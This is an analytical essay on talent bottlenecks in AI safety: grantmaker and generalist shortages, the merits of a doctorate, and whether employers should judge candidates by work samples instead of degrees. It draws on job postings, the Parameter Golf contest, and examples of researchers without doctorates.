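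The Generator Residency is a new three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. Its organisers argued in April 2026 that a shortage of generalists was the field's tightest constraint. They counted around 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected that year, and about seven fellowships for other work, with around 300 fellows. They also said that research vacancies draw dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often draw hundreds of applicants of whom five or fewer are qualified. They claimed that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but did not strongly claim that a generalist does more good. They published the argument to announce their programme, so they had an interest in its conclusion.

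The comparison between 300 and 2,500 is weaker than it looks because it doesn't account for the number of jobs. The organisers estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in the field and a few thousand do research, so fellowships train the two groups in roughly the same proportions as the field employs them. The number of qualified applicants per vacancy is much better evidence of a shortage, but that figure rests on the organisers' experience and on anecdotes from organisations they know. If the most serious gaps are in senior posts, a programme for juniors will take years to fill them.

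There is even less evidence of a shortage of founders. 80,000 Hours says the field lacks them, and a new organisation would create jobs for researchers as well as for its founder. Zurek thinks the field could probably use more founders, but she found only anecdotes and knew of no incubator that had reported too few promising applicants. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn fellowship. It also moved from two cohorts a year to three, which will increase the supply of new researchers.

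### Grantmakers

Most safety organisations outside the AI companies depend on grants, and someone has to assess each grant. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants.

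Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a shortage of grantmakers delays funding. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year. It regularly hires fewer people in a round than it planned to, and it extended the deadline for this round because too few people had applied. 80,000 Hours agrees that the field needs dozens more grantmakers, but its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

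The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced. He named five established organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. If money is sitting idle, a funder could send it to them. He added that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people temporarily to give away millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation.

Muehlhauser answered that some good organisations want money from other sources to avoid depending on one funder, and that others could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Some were waiting for a review that his staff had no time to do. He also expected the new staff to spend much of their time identifying missing projects and recruiting founders for them, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

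That reply explains why grantmakers are busy, but it also partly supports Alexander's point. Coefficient Giving could spend faster if it lowered its standard or did less to recruit founders. The shortage therefore depends on how it gives money away, though its approach may well be the best one. This approach also explains how a safety organisation can be short of money while its main funder has more than it can give out.

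Another commenter estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time staff and 50 grantmakers, or 28 staff per grantmaker, which doesn't seem like an impossible workload. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and thought it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could do safety work if funded, though nobody knows how many there are.

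A shortage of supervisors also limits hiring in grantmaking. Muehlhauser said that generalist grantmakers are often suitable straight out of university, and that several of his early hires moved a lot of money within 18 months. But Coefficient Giving can hire only a limited number of them without more experienced managers.

### Good researchers lost in screening

The view that recruits are plentiful assumes that programmes can recognise the good ones, which Zurek doubts. Even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later performance. Some fellowships get thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers have little time for each, and two similar programmes may look for different things. She thinks the field is probably losing many promising people for fairly random reasons.

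Her suggested remedies require few resources. A programme could tell strong candidates that it rejected them only for lack of space, or pass them directly to the interview stage of a similar programme. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) offers template letters that direct rejected people towards other opportunities and ways to improve. Some of MATS's interviewees proposed four-week trials, which would let organisations test four or five times as many candidates but would give up the research that a longer fellowship produces.

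Because many programmes have empty places, better screening could change both who gets in and how many. If every programme were full, it would change only who gets in. More accurate selection could also ease the shortage of supervisors, because better researchers should need less supervision. In the illustration above, if juniors became independent after two years instead of three, the same number of supervisors could offer 300 new places each year instead of 200.

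## The case for doing a doctorate

If the field is short of people who can supervise research, universities are an obvious place to look for them, since supervising students is part of a professor's job. The best-known arguments for doing a doctorate in AI safety are based much more on this supervision than on the degree itself.

### Jan Leike's advice in 2018

In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Leike, a member of DeepMind's safety team, at a time when most researchers entered the field through a university. Leike advised students to take a degree in computer science and mathematics, choose the harder courses, and publish at least one paper before applying for a doctorate, to prove they can do research. He said they should then find a supervisor with plenty of time for them, even if that person is not the most famous.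 He next recommended going to the main machine learning conferences to meet researchers, and finally getting a job at a laboratory. Leike had taken much the same route, completing a doctorate in Australia and spending six months at Oxford before joining DeepMind.

Leike said that employers usually required a doctorate for a research post, a rule that most AI companies have since relaxed or dropped. Even then, research engineers didn't strictly need one, Google Brain ran a residency that gave similar experience, and companies sometimes hired students halfway through their doctorates. He said that a PhD was "not actually the thing we care about". DeepMind wanted a set of research skills, which he thought free online courses did not teach. People who set up early as independent safety researchers tended not to succeed.

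Leike said this advice was hard to follow because so many professors had left for companies and admission to the best programmes had become extremely competitive.

### Gleave's argument

Six years later, doctorates had gone out of fashion among people entering AI safety. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued that this was a mistake in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, published in March 2024. The post mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, who finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022 and had earlier worked with Leike at DeepMind. He enjoyed his doctorate and says people in AI safety were surprised to hear it.

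His claim is narrower than the title suggests, since it concerns people who want to become research leads, whom he distinguishes mainly by their skill at developing their own agendas. He thinks a doctorate should be the default for them because it has a better record than most of the alternatives. He admits that the length, about five years, is unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within that time. For most roles, he says, a doctorate is not the best preparation. Someone who wants to be an excellent research contributor should instead join a strong engineering team, where they will learn to run experiments faster than a student would. A doctorate is also of limited use in communications, project management, field-building or operations.

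Gleave thinks researchers learn to develop agendas by trying many ideas and finding out which ones work, not by setting out to be an "ideas person". An experiment can take six months to show whether an idea is any good, but an experienced adviser can often see at once how promising it is. A student can therefore propose an idea every week and get useful feedback on it. The student also hears the adviser's reasons, and can try to predict what other professors, postdoctoral researchers and senior students will say. Eventually the student starts to disagree with the adviser, which Gleave takes as a sign of becoming a research lead.

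The size of this advantage depends on how often advisers are right. Suppose half of all ideas work, and a student spends five years on a doctorate, working 48 weeks a year. Ten six-month experiments would settle ten ideas, and each result would supply one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the same time, the student could hear 240 weekly verdicts from an adviser. The table shows how much information those verdicts would supply if the adviser's mistakes were random.

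| How often the adviser is right | Bits per verdict | Bits from 240 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 7 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 28 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 67 |

At 70%, the adviser supplies nearly three times as much information as the ten experiments, but at 60% the adviser supplies less. Even then, the student gets information from both.

Experts may be closer to the bottom of that range than Gleave supposes. In a test reported in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts in language processing read pairs of research ideas and predicted which would score better on a set of benchmarks. A language model trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and beat the experts by a large margin.

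That test was probably harder than an adviser's job. It compared ideas that may both look promising, while an adviser mostly needs to recognise the hopeless ones and can question the student who had the idea. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also calls such results very hard to predict, but says that researchers routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work. Still, the trained models learned to predict results from records of past research, without an adviser. A student could probably get some of the same practice by guessing the results of published papers before reading them.

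Gleave says that where someone studies matters enormously, because a student surrounded by mediocre researchers will learn much less. He compares professors in top departments, who have at least ten years of research experience, to senior team leads at top companies.

### What else a student gets

A doctoral programme almost guarantees three to five years of funding. Gleave thinks this is long enough for a student whose adviser doesn't interfere much to try two or more ambitious agendas that may well fail. Many students waste the opportunity on safe, incremental work, and some struggle without more structure.

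The adviser also has a reason to help, because universities and colleagues judge professors partly by how well their students do. An adviser therefore wants each student to publish good papers as first author and get a good job. Because of the pressure to publish, students learn to write for other machine learning researchers and defend their results. Gleave considers these skills important for persuading the wider field to take safety seriously.

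He thinks students should spend the first year or two learning to run projects under someone who has time for them. If necessary, these can be other people's projects with no connection to safety. Meanwhile, students can keep a list of their own ideas and write one or two pages on the best ones. They then move on to their own projects, and only later to a whole agenda.

Students also pick up basic experimental habits. Gleave's examples are comparing a method with a baseline, running it with several random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. Suppose a new training method scores 74% on a safety test. That number means little without a baseline, such as the standard method's score on the same test. If the standard method scores 71%, the difference could still be luck, because training involves random choices, so the same method's results vary between runs. Leike mentioned a type of AI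 system whose performance could vary greatly across ten runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes those choices. A careful researcher therefore repeats both methods with several seeds and reports a confidence interval for each, a range that shows how uncertain the average is. If the results are 74% and 71%, each give or take five points, the experiment hasn't shown that the new method is better.

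Gleave says that these habits are "remarkably often missing" from work by people in AI safety who have neither done a doctorate nor had close guidance from an experienced researcher. The second condition implies that a good mentor outside a university can teach the same habits, in which case the doctorate is valuable mainly because it reliably comes with a mentor.

### Why not work independently or take an engineering job?

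Independent researchers have as much freedom as doctoral students and none of the pressure to publish. But by default they work alone, which Gleave thinks is bad for motivation. He points out that even entrepreneurs, who are unusually driven, are usually advised to find a co-founder. Without a mentor, independent researchers must also develop each idea until the results show whether it works. He thinks this is a relatively small problem in mechanistic interpretability, where experiments produce results quickly, but a much bigger one in areas where experiments are slow.

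Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that few good mentors can spare it. A commenter disagreed, pointing to the many established researchers who volunteer for programmes such as MATS. Another replied that those programmes last months, while developing good research taste probably takes years. The shortage of supervisors in safety organisations supports Gleave, at least for mentoring lasting several years.

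Money is another problem for independent researchers. Bilal Chughtai says in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) that grants for independent research had become much harder to get and were unpredictable over the long term. He thinks a doctorate offers about as much freedom with far more security, and that even one outside the top-ranked programmes is probably better than independent research for most people. He had completed a safety research programme and about a year of technical work before applying, and his advice is mainly for people who have just finished such a programme and have no firm plans. Applying takes a few days to a few weeks, and a student who gets a better offer can leave.

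Engineering jobs usually come with colleagues and a manager, but Gleave objects that an engineer may become very good at testing other people's ideas without ever having to choose one. Large companies often set research agendas from the top, and safety non-profits often have an agenda before they hire. Many non-profits also have fairly junior staff, who may not be good mentors. He still recommends such jobs for the first year or two of a future lead's career, since companies teach engineering faster and better than universities do. The danger is that people get used to the salary and can't face the large pay cut of a doctorate.

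Gleave's description of companies doesn't fit all of them. One commenter, who had no undergraduate degree and a background more in engineering than research, published papers without much mentorship and then joined OpenAI. This person had spent substantial time on their own research directions and got direct guidance from a manager, but warned others not to generalise from such an unusual case. Another commenter thought five years as a research engineer was probably somewhat better research training than most doctorates. Gleave himself says that working as an engineer at a top safety non-profit probably beats a doctorate in a low-ranked programme where nobody studies safety.

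A doctorate may also do more to enlarge the field than a job at a safety organisation. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who began and then quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, argues mostly against the degree but includes one of the better arguments for it. If someone turns down a job at a safety organisation, another person who cares about safety will usually take it, but a doctoral place might otherwise go to a student with no interest in the subject. In that case, each safety-minded student adds a supervised place to a field that has too few.

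### Bad methods and obscure writing

The first commenter on Gleave's post said it left out the most important objection, which was that many doctorates teach bad methods and faulty inference, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter added that they train students to write in a way that sounds clever but hides the meaning, and encourage researchers to treat ideas as property. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a doctorate under an adviser who lacked integrity or did poor work.

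Gleave accepted much of this. He said that some labs put publishing above everything else and ignore fraud, and that applicants should never join one. To identify such labs, he advised studying an adviser's papers and asking the adviser's students hard questions. But he rejected the conclusion. He argued that a student with a poor adviser still learns from courses, labmates, postdoctoral researchers and peer review, and has to decide whom to listen to. He had seen plenty of people study under flawed advisers, and most became fine researchers.

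He didn't directly answer the complaint about writing. Having to publish makes students write often, but reviewers may reward a paper that looks difficult over one that is easy to follow. Students can get good at writing conference papers and still be bad at explaining their work to anyone else.

A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive science said that students do practise developing and judging research programmes, but usually for less than 1% of their working time. Gleave's own minimum, an hour with a mentor every other week, is 1% of a 50-hour week. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about whether so little practice is enough. The commenter also thought most advisers were too stressed to spend much time on training, in which case many students won't get even that hour.

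### Mental health

Another commenter called doctorates "very depressing and not very well paid", and worried that so many students advise against starting one. The best evidence on the first complaint comes from two studies of Swedish health records, which cover students in every field, not only computer science.

Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues (2024), in *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared*, followed 3,407 people who started a doctorate in Sweden between 2009 and 2011. In a given year, 6.7% of the students were diagnosed with or treated for depression, compared with 5.6% of people who had stopped after a master's degree. The whole gap appeared after the students enrolled, which suggests that the doctorate caused it. An earlier review of surveys had found significant symptoms of depression in 24% of doctoral students. Keloharju and colleagues estimated a comparable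 Swedish rate of only 10.4%, even after adjusting for differences such as the many people with symptoms who never see a doctor.

Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, measured prescriptions for all psychiatric medication. Before starting the doctorate, future PhD students used this medication at about the same rate as similar people with master's degrees. Their use had risen by 40% by the fifth year of the doctorate and fell notably after that, when most of them graduated. Use rose in most disciplines, but not in medicine and health sciences.

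These results are consistent, since 6.7% is about a fifth higher than 5.6% and the first study averages over early and late years. The harm is real but much smaller than the surveys suggested, at least in Sweden. Swedish universities employ their doctoral students, who have a right to change supervisor if there is a conflict. Two-thirds of the surveys in the earlier review came from the United States, where academic life is arguably more competitive, so American students may well fare worse.

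Gleave agrees that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, but he attributes much of the strain to learning to lead research, because trying to create something new with little feedback is draining anywhere. To him, independent researchers and staff at some safety non-profits seem to suffer about as much. The Swedish studies can't test this, since they compare students with master's graduates in general rather than with others learning to do research. He does say that people often have better mental health in more structured jobs, and that anyone at high risk should seriously consider an alternative. He suggests that people find out whether they would enjoy a doctorate by trying some research at a university and talking to students in the departments they are considering.

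### Judging which results matter

Gleave concedes more on safety than on any other subject. He says a doctorate teaches people very well how to predict a project's outcome and get ideas to work, but teaches them very little about whether the result would matter for safety. Academic incentives are mostly unrelated to real-world effects. A student surrounded by people who don't care about safety has to learn to judge this elsewhere, for example at safety conferences, during an internship, or in a reading group where one member defends another researcher's agenda and the rest attack it.

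*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* describes academics who invent a problem, convince themselves that it's important and then spend years on it. Staff at an AI company hear about safety problems as they arise and can use a solution immediately, while a student is lucky if someone at a company reads their paper. The piece still lists building research taste as a good reason to do a doctorate, because people don't develop it when a manager tells them what to work on.

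Limited access to compute and models makes it even harder for students to work on the most relevant problems. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then need someone with a larger budget to test it at scale. The German student regularly dropped ideas because there wasn't enough compute to test them. Gleave himself has since said that academic computer science "is not structured to support" training the largest models, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Creating benchmarks, looking for ways to break a model's safeguards, and much interpretability research need far less hardware, so students interested in those areas lose less by staying at a university.

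Some people change direction during a doctorate. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on interviews with eleven people in the field, reports that Alex Turner was midway through a doctorate on something else when he became convinced that AI safety was a serious problem. He then changed his topic and his supervisor. Ethan Perez, the central example of an Iterator, moved towards safety during his doctorate at New York University, partly after reading about AI debate. Both were free to switch, but the reading that persuaded them came from outside their programmes.

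### Does the training work, or the admissions process?

Top programmes admit people who can already do some research, so their graduates might have become good researchers anyway. Gleave raised this possibility himself when he defended students of poor advisers. He said that the admissions process "might be doing a lot of work" and that it was hard to know how the same people would have developed without a doctorate.

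This weakens his claim that doctorates have a better record than most alternatives. Of the eleven people interviewed, three had left a doctorate and almost all the others had finished one or were still doing one. The sample is small and drawn from people who had succeeded, and it can't separate the effects of training from those of selection. Some interviewees seem to have done well without finishing the degree. William Saunders, for example, left before writing a thesis and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. He had already worked at Google and done an internship in safety research, so his case is weak evidence of what the doctorate added.

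Gleave's point about missing baselines and confidence intervals is better evidence that a doctorate teaches something, because these are specific habits that people have to learn. But it is his impression of other people's work, and he didn't compare people who were equally able at the start. The habits are also part of careful execution, so they don't show that a doctorate improves research taste, which is the main reason he gives for doing one.

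### Whether research leads can find work

Even if a doctorate produces good research leads, those leads need somewhere to work. Ryan Carey, in a comment on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, agreed with almost all of Gleave's argument but found it hard to encourage people to become leads, because he had become one himself and seen few attractive jobs. He said large funders mostly wanted work in a few areas, while smaller ones could take three months or more to answer and then paid for only a year. Professors, he added, had to teach a lot and earned well below what a research contributor could make. Carey wanted an organisation that would hire leads to pursue whatever they thought best.

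L Rudolf L, another commenter, doubted that such an organisation could choose its researchers well, because no easy test identifies research talent in general and experts judge ideas well only in their own area. He suggested appointing several department heads with different agendas and letting each pick promising leads in their area.

Gleave called Carey's point important. He said there was huge demand for research leads, but employers and funders often had narrow interests and no time to study an unfamiliar idea without a strong sign that it was promising. His own institute also favoured agendas that suited its style of research. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which employers wanted far more Iterators than Connectors, who are close to what Gleave means by research leads. A student who spends five years developing an original agenda may therefore find it harder to get work than one who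 becomes very good at an agenda that funders already like.

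## The case for judging people by their work instead of their degrees

Some employers and researchers think a degree is a slow and indirect way to find out whether someone can do AI research, and that employers have little reason to require one when they can see the person's work. AI research is unusually easy to inspect. A biologist needs a laboratory, and a historian may spend years in archives before there is a book to judge, but a 19-year-old with a laptop and rented chips can reproduce a machine learning experiment in a week, improve on it and publish the code for others to run and check.

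This argument is about how to recognise ability, so it doesn't contradict Gleave's claim that a doctorate is a good way to acquire it. A company could judge applicants only by their work and still find that most of the people it hired had doctorates.

### How well can work show ability?

OpenAI tried judging people by their work in 2026 with a public contest, Parameter Golf. Contestants had to train the best language model they could in ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and its code and weights had to fit into 16 megabytes. OpenAI scored each model in bits per byte on text it had not seen in training. This is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. OpenAI's simple baseline scored 1.22, and the best entry in a track for unusual approaches reached 1.12. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from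 over 1,000 people in eight weeks. OpenAI staff reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard.

OpenAI also used the contest to recruit. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reports that top performers might get interviews, as the company planned to hire a small group of junior researchers. In *Want a Job at OpenAI?*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Sherry that a creative person can learn technical skills more easily than a technical expert can learn creativity. After the contest, OpenAI concluded that open-ended challenges can reveal "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence".

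Parameter Golf probably tested persistence better than taste. OpenAI chose the problem and the measure of success, so entrants never had to decide what was worth studying, which is much of a research lead's job. Such a contest should be better at finding Iterators than Connectors. It would also be harder to run for safety research, where people may not accept the same score. A researcher who claims to have made a model more honest must first persuade others that the test measures honesty.

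AI agents have made public results harder to interpret. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using them. According to AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026), Weco's agent Aiden produced seven of the 47 accepted record entries. Many submissions made small changes to the leading ones, and agents sometimes copied an entry that broke the rules and built on it. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions and relied on its own agent to flag entries for human review. A good result online is therefore weaker evidence about the person who posted it than it used to be, though an interviewer can still ask why they made each choice.

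Even when the employer is certain that the applicant did the work, a degree may add some information. Suppose that 30% of applicants with doctorates and 10% of those without would make good researchers. Suppose that a good researcher has an 80% chance of producing a strong work sample, and anyone else has a 10% chance. The table shows how likely each type of applicant is to be a good researcher once the employer has seen the sample.

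| | Strong sample | Weak sample |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 77% | 9% |
| No doctorate | 47% | 2% |

An employer who looked only at degrees would choose someone with a 9% chance of being good over someone with a 47% chance. But an employer who ignored degrees would treat applicants with a 77% chance and a 47% chance as equal. A better test would narrow that gap to 97% and 90% if unsuitable applicants produced a strong sample only 1% of the time. The case for ignoring degrees altogether therefore depends on very accurate evidence from work.

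### What employers ask for

Anthropic tells applicants that it cares about what they can do, not where they learned it. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that about half of its technical staff have doctorates, about half had no earlier experience in machine learning, and plenty of employees never went to college. The page advises people to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV.

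The two halves may overlap a lot. A physicist with a doctorate and no background in machine learning belongs to both, so the figures don't show that half the staff taught themselves to do research. "Technical staff" also includes engineers, and the share with doctorates may be higher among people whose main job is research.

Some of Anthropic's research postings seem stricter than its careers page, but they treat an advanced degree as a preference at most, and even the bachelor's degree has a substitute. *Research Engineer, Pre-training* lists a master's degree or doctorate first among the qualifications, but it sets the minimum at a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. A posting for another team, which studies how models improve with scale, listed an advanced degree both as a sign of a good fit and as something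 strong candidates need not have. *Research Engineer*, which uses newer wording, asks for a bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training and experience.

OpenAI says in its *Interview guide* that it is "not credential-driven." Applicants who pass the first screening take at least one skills assessment, such as a coding interview or a take-home project, and then have four to six hours of interviews with four to six people. OpenAI's *Research Scientist* posting mentions no degree but asks for a record of new ideas, shown by accomplishments such as first-author publications or projects. Candidates must also be able to choose important problems and carry out long projects on their own.

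An undergraduate could start at OpenAI on a higher base salary than some people with a new doctorate. OpenAI's *Research Scientist, PhD* (2026) is for people who are doing a doctorate or have just finished one, and offers a base salary of $250,000 to $380,000. *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), posted a month later, is for current undergraduates and recent graduates who have done well in mathematics or programming competitions. It offers them permanent research jobs at $295,000 after a month of training.

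OpenAI justifies the early-career scheme by saying that many of its strongest researchers first stood out in such competitions. That is weak evidence unless we also know how many weaker researchers and rejected applicants did well in them. An Olympiad medal shows that someone could solve hard problems under time pressure at 17, but it isn't a sample of AI research. That makes it rather like a credential, though quicker to earn than a doctorate.

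OpenAI has hired self-taught people for several years. When it announced a residency that began in 2022, it said that earlier mentorship programmes had led to more than 20 full-time hires in three years, or one in six of its technical staff. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) offers $18,300 a month for six months to people with strong ability "regardless of formal credentials". Residents still need to be excellent programmers and comfortable with linear algebra, statistics and calculus.

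OpenAI's stated requirements for safety research vary. In its alignment posting, *Researcher*, OpenAI asks for a doctorate or equivalent research experience. For a safety fellowship, OpenAI (2026) prioritised research ability, technical judgement and execution over specific credentials, but it required references, which some beginners may find harder to get than a degree.

Google DeepMind mentions doctorates most often, but its requirements vary. In July 2026, its posting *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind* (2026) required a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent practical experience, along with contributions to peer-reviewed publications. *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, a posting for the same team on the company's own job board, lists a doctorate or equivalent experience only as preferred. *Research Scientist, Agent Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), posted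 a week after the first, asked for a bachelor's or master's degree or equivalent experience, with a doctorate preferred. *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026) has a similar rule but also requires five years of software development.

Requirements for "equivalent experience" can be demanding. Google DeepMind accepts at least five years of research at leading AI companies in place of a doctorate for its *Research Scientist, AI for Extreme Weather Forecasting* role. That takes about as long as the degree, and another leading company must already have hired the applicant.

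Some publication requirements can be met without an accepted paper. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Language, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least one submission to a conference, journal or public repository, so a paper that no reviewer has accepted would count. Its *Research Scientist, World Models, DeepMind* (2026) accepts software releases or open-source projects as well as publications.

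None of this shows whom the companies hire. Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca explained in *Applying for technical roles*, an older DeepMind guide, that most new research scientists already had a doctorate, although the company set no particular degree requirement and liked to see side projects. They added that research engineers could also lead projects, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi. The interviews included a broad quiz on computer science, statistics, mathematics and machine learning, and Rosca, a research engineer, prepared by rereading her university lecture notes. Such a test can favour graduates even when the company doesn't require a degree.

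### Researchers without doctorates

Walter Pitts, one of the founders of the field, never earned a doctorate. History of Information's *McCulloch & Pitts Publish the First Mathematical Model of a Neural Network* describes him as a self-taught logician. He was about 20 when he and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch published their model in 1943. McCulloch had been stuck on how to describe mathematically what happens when a chain of neurons forms a loop, so that its output becomes its own input, and Pitts had the mathematics to do it. Pitts later became a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and continued to publish. *Walter Pitts* lists him as a co-author of a well-known 1959 paper on the signals a frog's eye sends to its brain.

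Pitts had no degree, but he had more supervision from a senior scientist than most doctoral students get. He lived in McCulloch's house, and the two men worked together late at night.

Chris Olah left the University of Toronto without a degree. He became known for unusually clear blog posts explaining neural networks, worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, and co-founded Anthropic, where he leads interpretability research. Alec Radford studied at Olin College, a small engineering college in Massachusetts, and has no doctorate. While at a start-up he co-founded, he was first author of an influential paper on generating images. He then joined OpenAI and was first author of the papers on its first two GPT language models, in 2018 and 2019.

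Will DePue is a more recent example. Sherry reports that he dropped out of college in 2022, trained his first models in his bedroom by following Andrej Karpathy's YouTube lessons, and now runs a research team at OpenAI. Several members of his team are former mathematicians, neuroscientists and physicists who also have no formal education in machine learning, though some may well have doctorates in their original fields.

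The most striking case is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Eight people at Google introduced it in the June 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*.

| Author | Highest degree at the time |
|---|---|
| Ashish Vaswani | Doctorate |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Doctorate |
| Niki Parmar | Master's |
| Llion Jones | Master's |
| Illia Polosukhin | Master's |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | No doctorate; had studied at the Technical University of Berlin |
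| Noam Shazeer | Bachelor's |
| Aidan Gomez | None; he was still an undergraduate |

"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, six of whom had no doctorate. Two of those six proposed its central ideas. According to the paper's note on contributions, Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older recurrent design, which reads text one step at a time, with self-attention, which relates all the words in a passage to each other directly. Shazeer proposed the particular forms of attention that the model uses. This is good evidence that people can develop research taste without a doctorate.

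"Attention Is All You Need" is not evidence that people without doctorates can do important research alone. Uszkoreit and Shazeer had spent many years at Google among experienced researchers, and Gomez was an intern working with Kaiser. Nearly all the authors had also spent several years at university.

These careers prove that a doctorate is not necessary, even for the most important work, and Olah's proves the same about a bachelor's degree. They don't prove that degrees are useless, and a beginner can't estimate the odds from them, because people remember the successes. A hundred well-known researchers without doctorates could be the successes among 500 people who tried or among 500,000.

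### DeepSeek's authors

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many commentators credited a team of young, inexperienced researchers. If they were right, DeepSeek would be a strong example of success without the usual qualifications. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) checked this account against OpenAlex, a database of research publications. It found records for 211 of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers and compared them with the 265 authors listed for OpenAI's o1 model.

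| | DeepSeek | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of works | 24 | 16 |
| Median citations | 249 | 338 |
| Average citations | 1,059 | 4,403 |

Zegart and Johnston conclude that DeepSeek's team was "not so green after all". The typical DeepSeek author had published more than the typical o1 author but had fewer citations. OpenAI's average citation count was much higher because a few of its authors were very highly cited. The 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501 citations, above the OpenAI median.

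Their study doesn't record degrees. Someone linked to a university could have been an undergraduate, a doctoral student or a professor there. Not all the authors are researchers, either. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model has 197 authors, of whom about 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

OpenAlex may also have confused people who share a name. The past and present employers it lists for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston and a maker of fuel cells. It shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, though his publicly known career has been in China. If OpenAlex merged several people into one, the DeepSeek authors would look more experienced than they were. Common Chinese names make this mistake more likely for DeepSeek than for OpenAI.

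The study weakens the popular story but doesn't disprove it. Many of DeepSeek's staff probably had published work that an employer could have judged directly, but these figures don't show how many had finished a doctorate.

### If half the staff have doctorates

Anthropic offers its figure of about half as a sign that people without doctorates are welcome, but the figure also means that people with doctorates are heavily over-represented. About 2% of American adults hold a doctorate, so out of a million adults, roughly 20,000 have one and 980,000 don't. If a company employs 500 people from each group, it employs 2.5% of those with a doctorate and about 0.05% of those without, which makes someone with a doctorate about 49 times as likely to work there.

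That number overstates the advantage, because most adults have never wanted to do AI research. A fairer comparison would include only people who applied, or those with the basic skills. If half the staff have doctorates, and p is the share of the comparison group with doctorates, then a person with a doctorate is (1 − p)/p times as likely to be on the staff as a person without one.

| Share with doctorates in the comparison group | Relative chance of working there |
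|---|---|
| 2% (all adults) | 49 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.7 |

If 60% of serious applicants had doctorates, people without one would do better than those with one. Anthropic doesn't publish what share of its applicants have doctorates, so outsiders can't tell which row applies.

Training and signalling could each explain the over-representation, just as they could among research leads. If the explanation is signalling, the people the company hires without a doctorate have probably had to show better work. Self-selection could also explain it, since people who love research are more likely both to start a doctorate and to apply to an AI company. That would raise the share of applicants with doctorates before the company chose anyone.

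Comparing the two halves of the staff wouldn't show which explanation is right. The company has already rejected the weak candidates from both groups, so those who remain could be equally good either way.

### Who still needs papers

An employer that stops asking for a doctorate may still ask for the things people produce during one. First-author papers take time, computing power and usually advice from someone experienced, and a doctorate is one of the few arrangements that pay a beginner to write them for several years. People with a demanding job or little money will find it harder to build a public record in their spare time, however able they are. Parameter Golf helped with computing power by offering up to $1 million in credits, at most about $1,000 per participant, but it did not pay entrants for their time.

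Foreign applicants also need a government's permission to work. OpenAI required members of its early-career cohort to have U.S. work authorization by their start date. Anthropic sponsors visas only for eligible roles, and it warns in some postings that it can't get a visa for every candidate.

The H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, is for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree, and the worker must have that degree or its equivalent. Immigration officials generally count three years of skilled experience as one year of college. Someone who never went to college would need about 12 years of experience to replace a four-year degree.

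The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no degree requirement. But an applicant in science who hasn't won a major international prize must usually meet at least three of eight criteria, which include scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance and experience judging other people's work. A self-taught 20-year-old who writes excellent code could pass every interview at an AI company and still be unable to take the job.

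## The view that a way of thinking matters most

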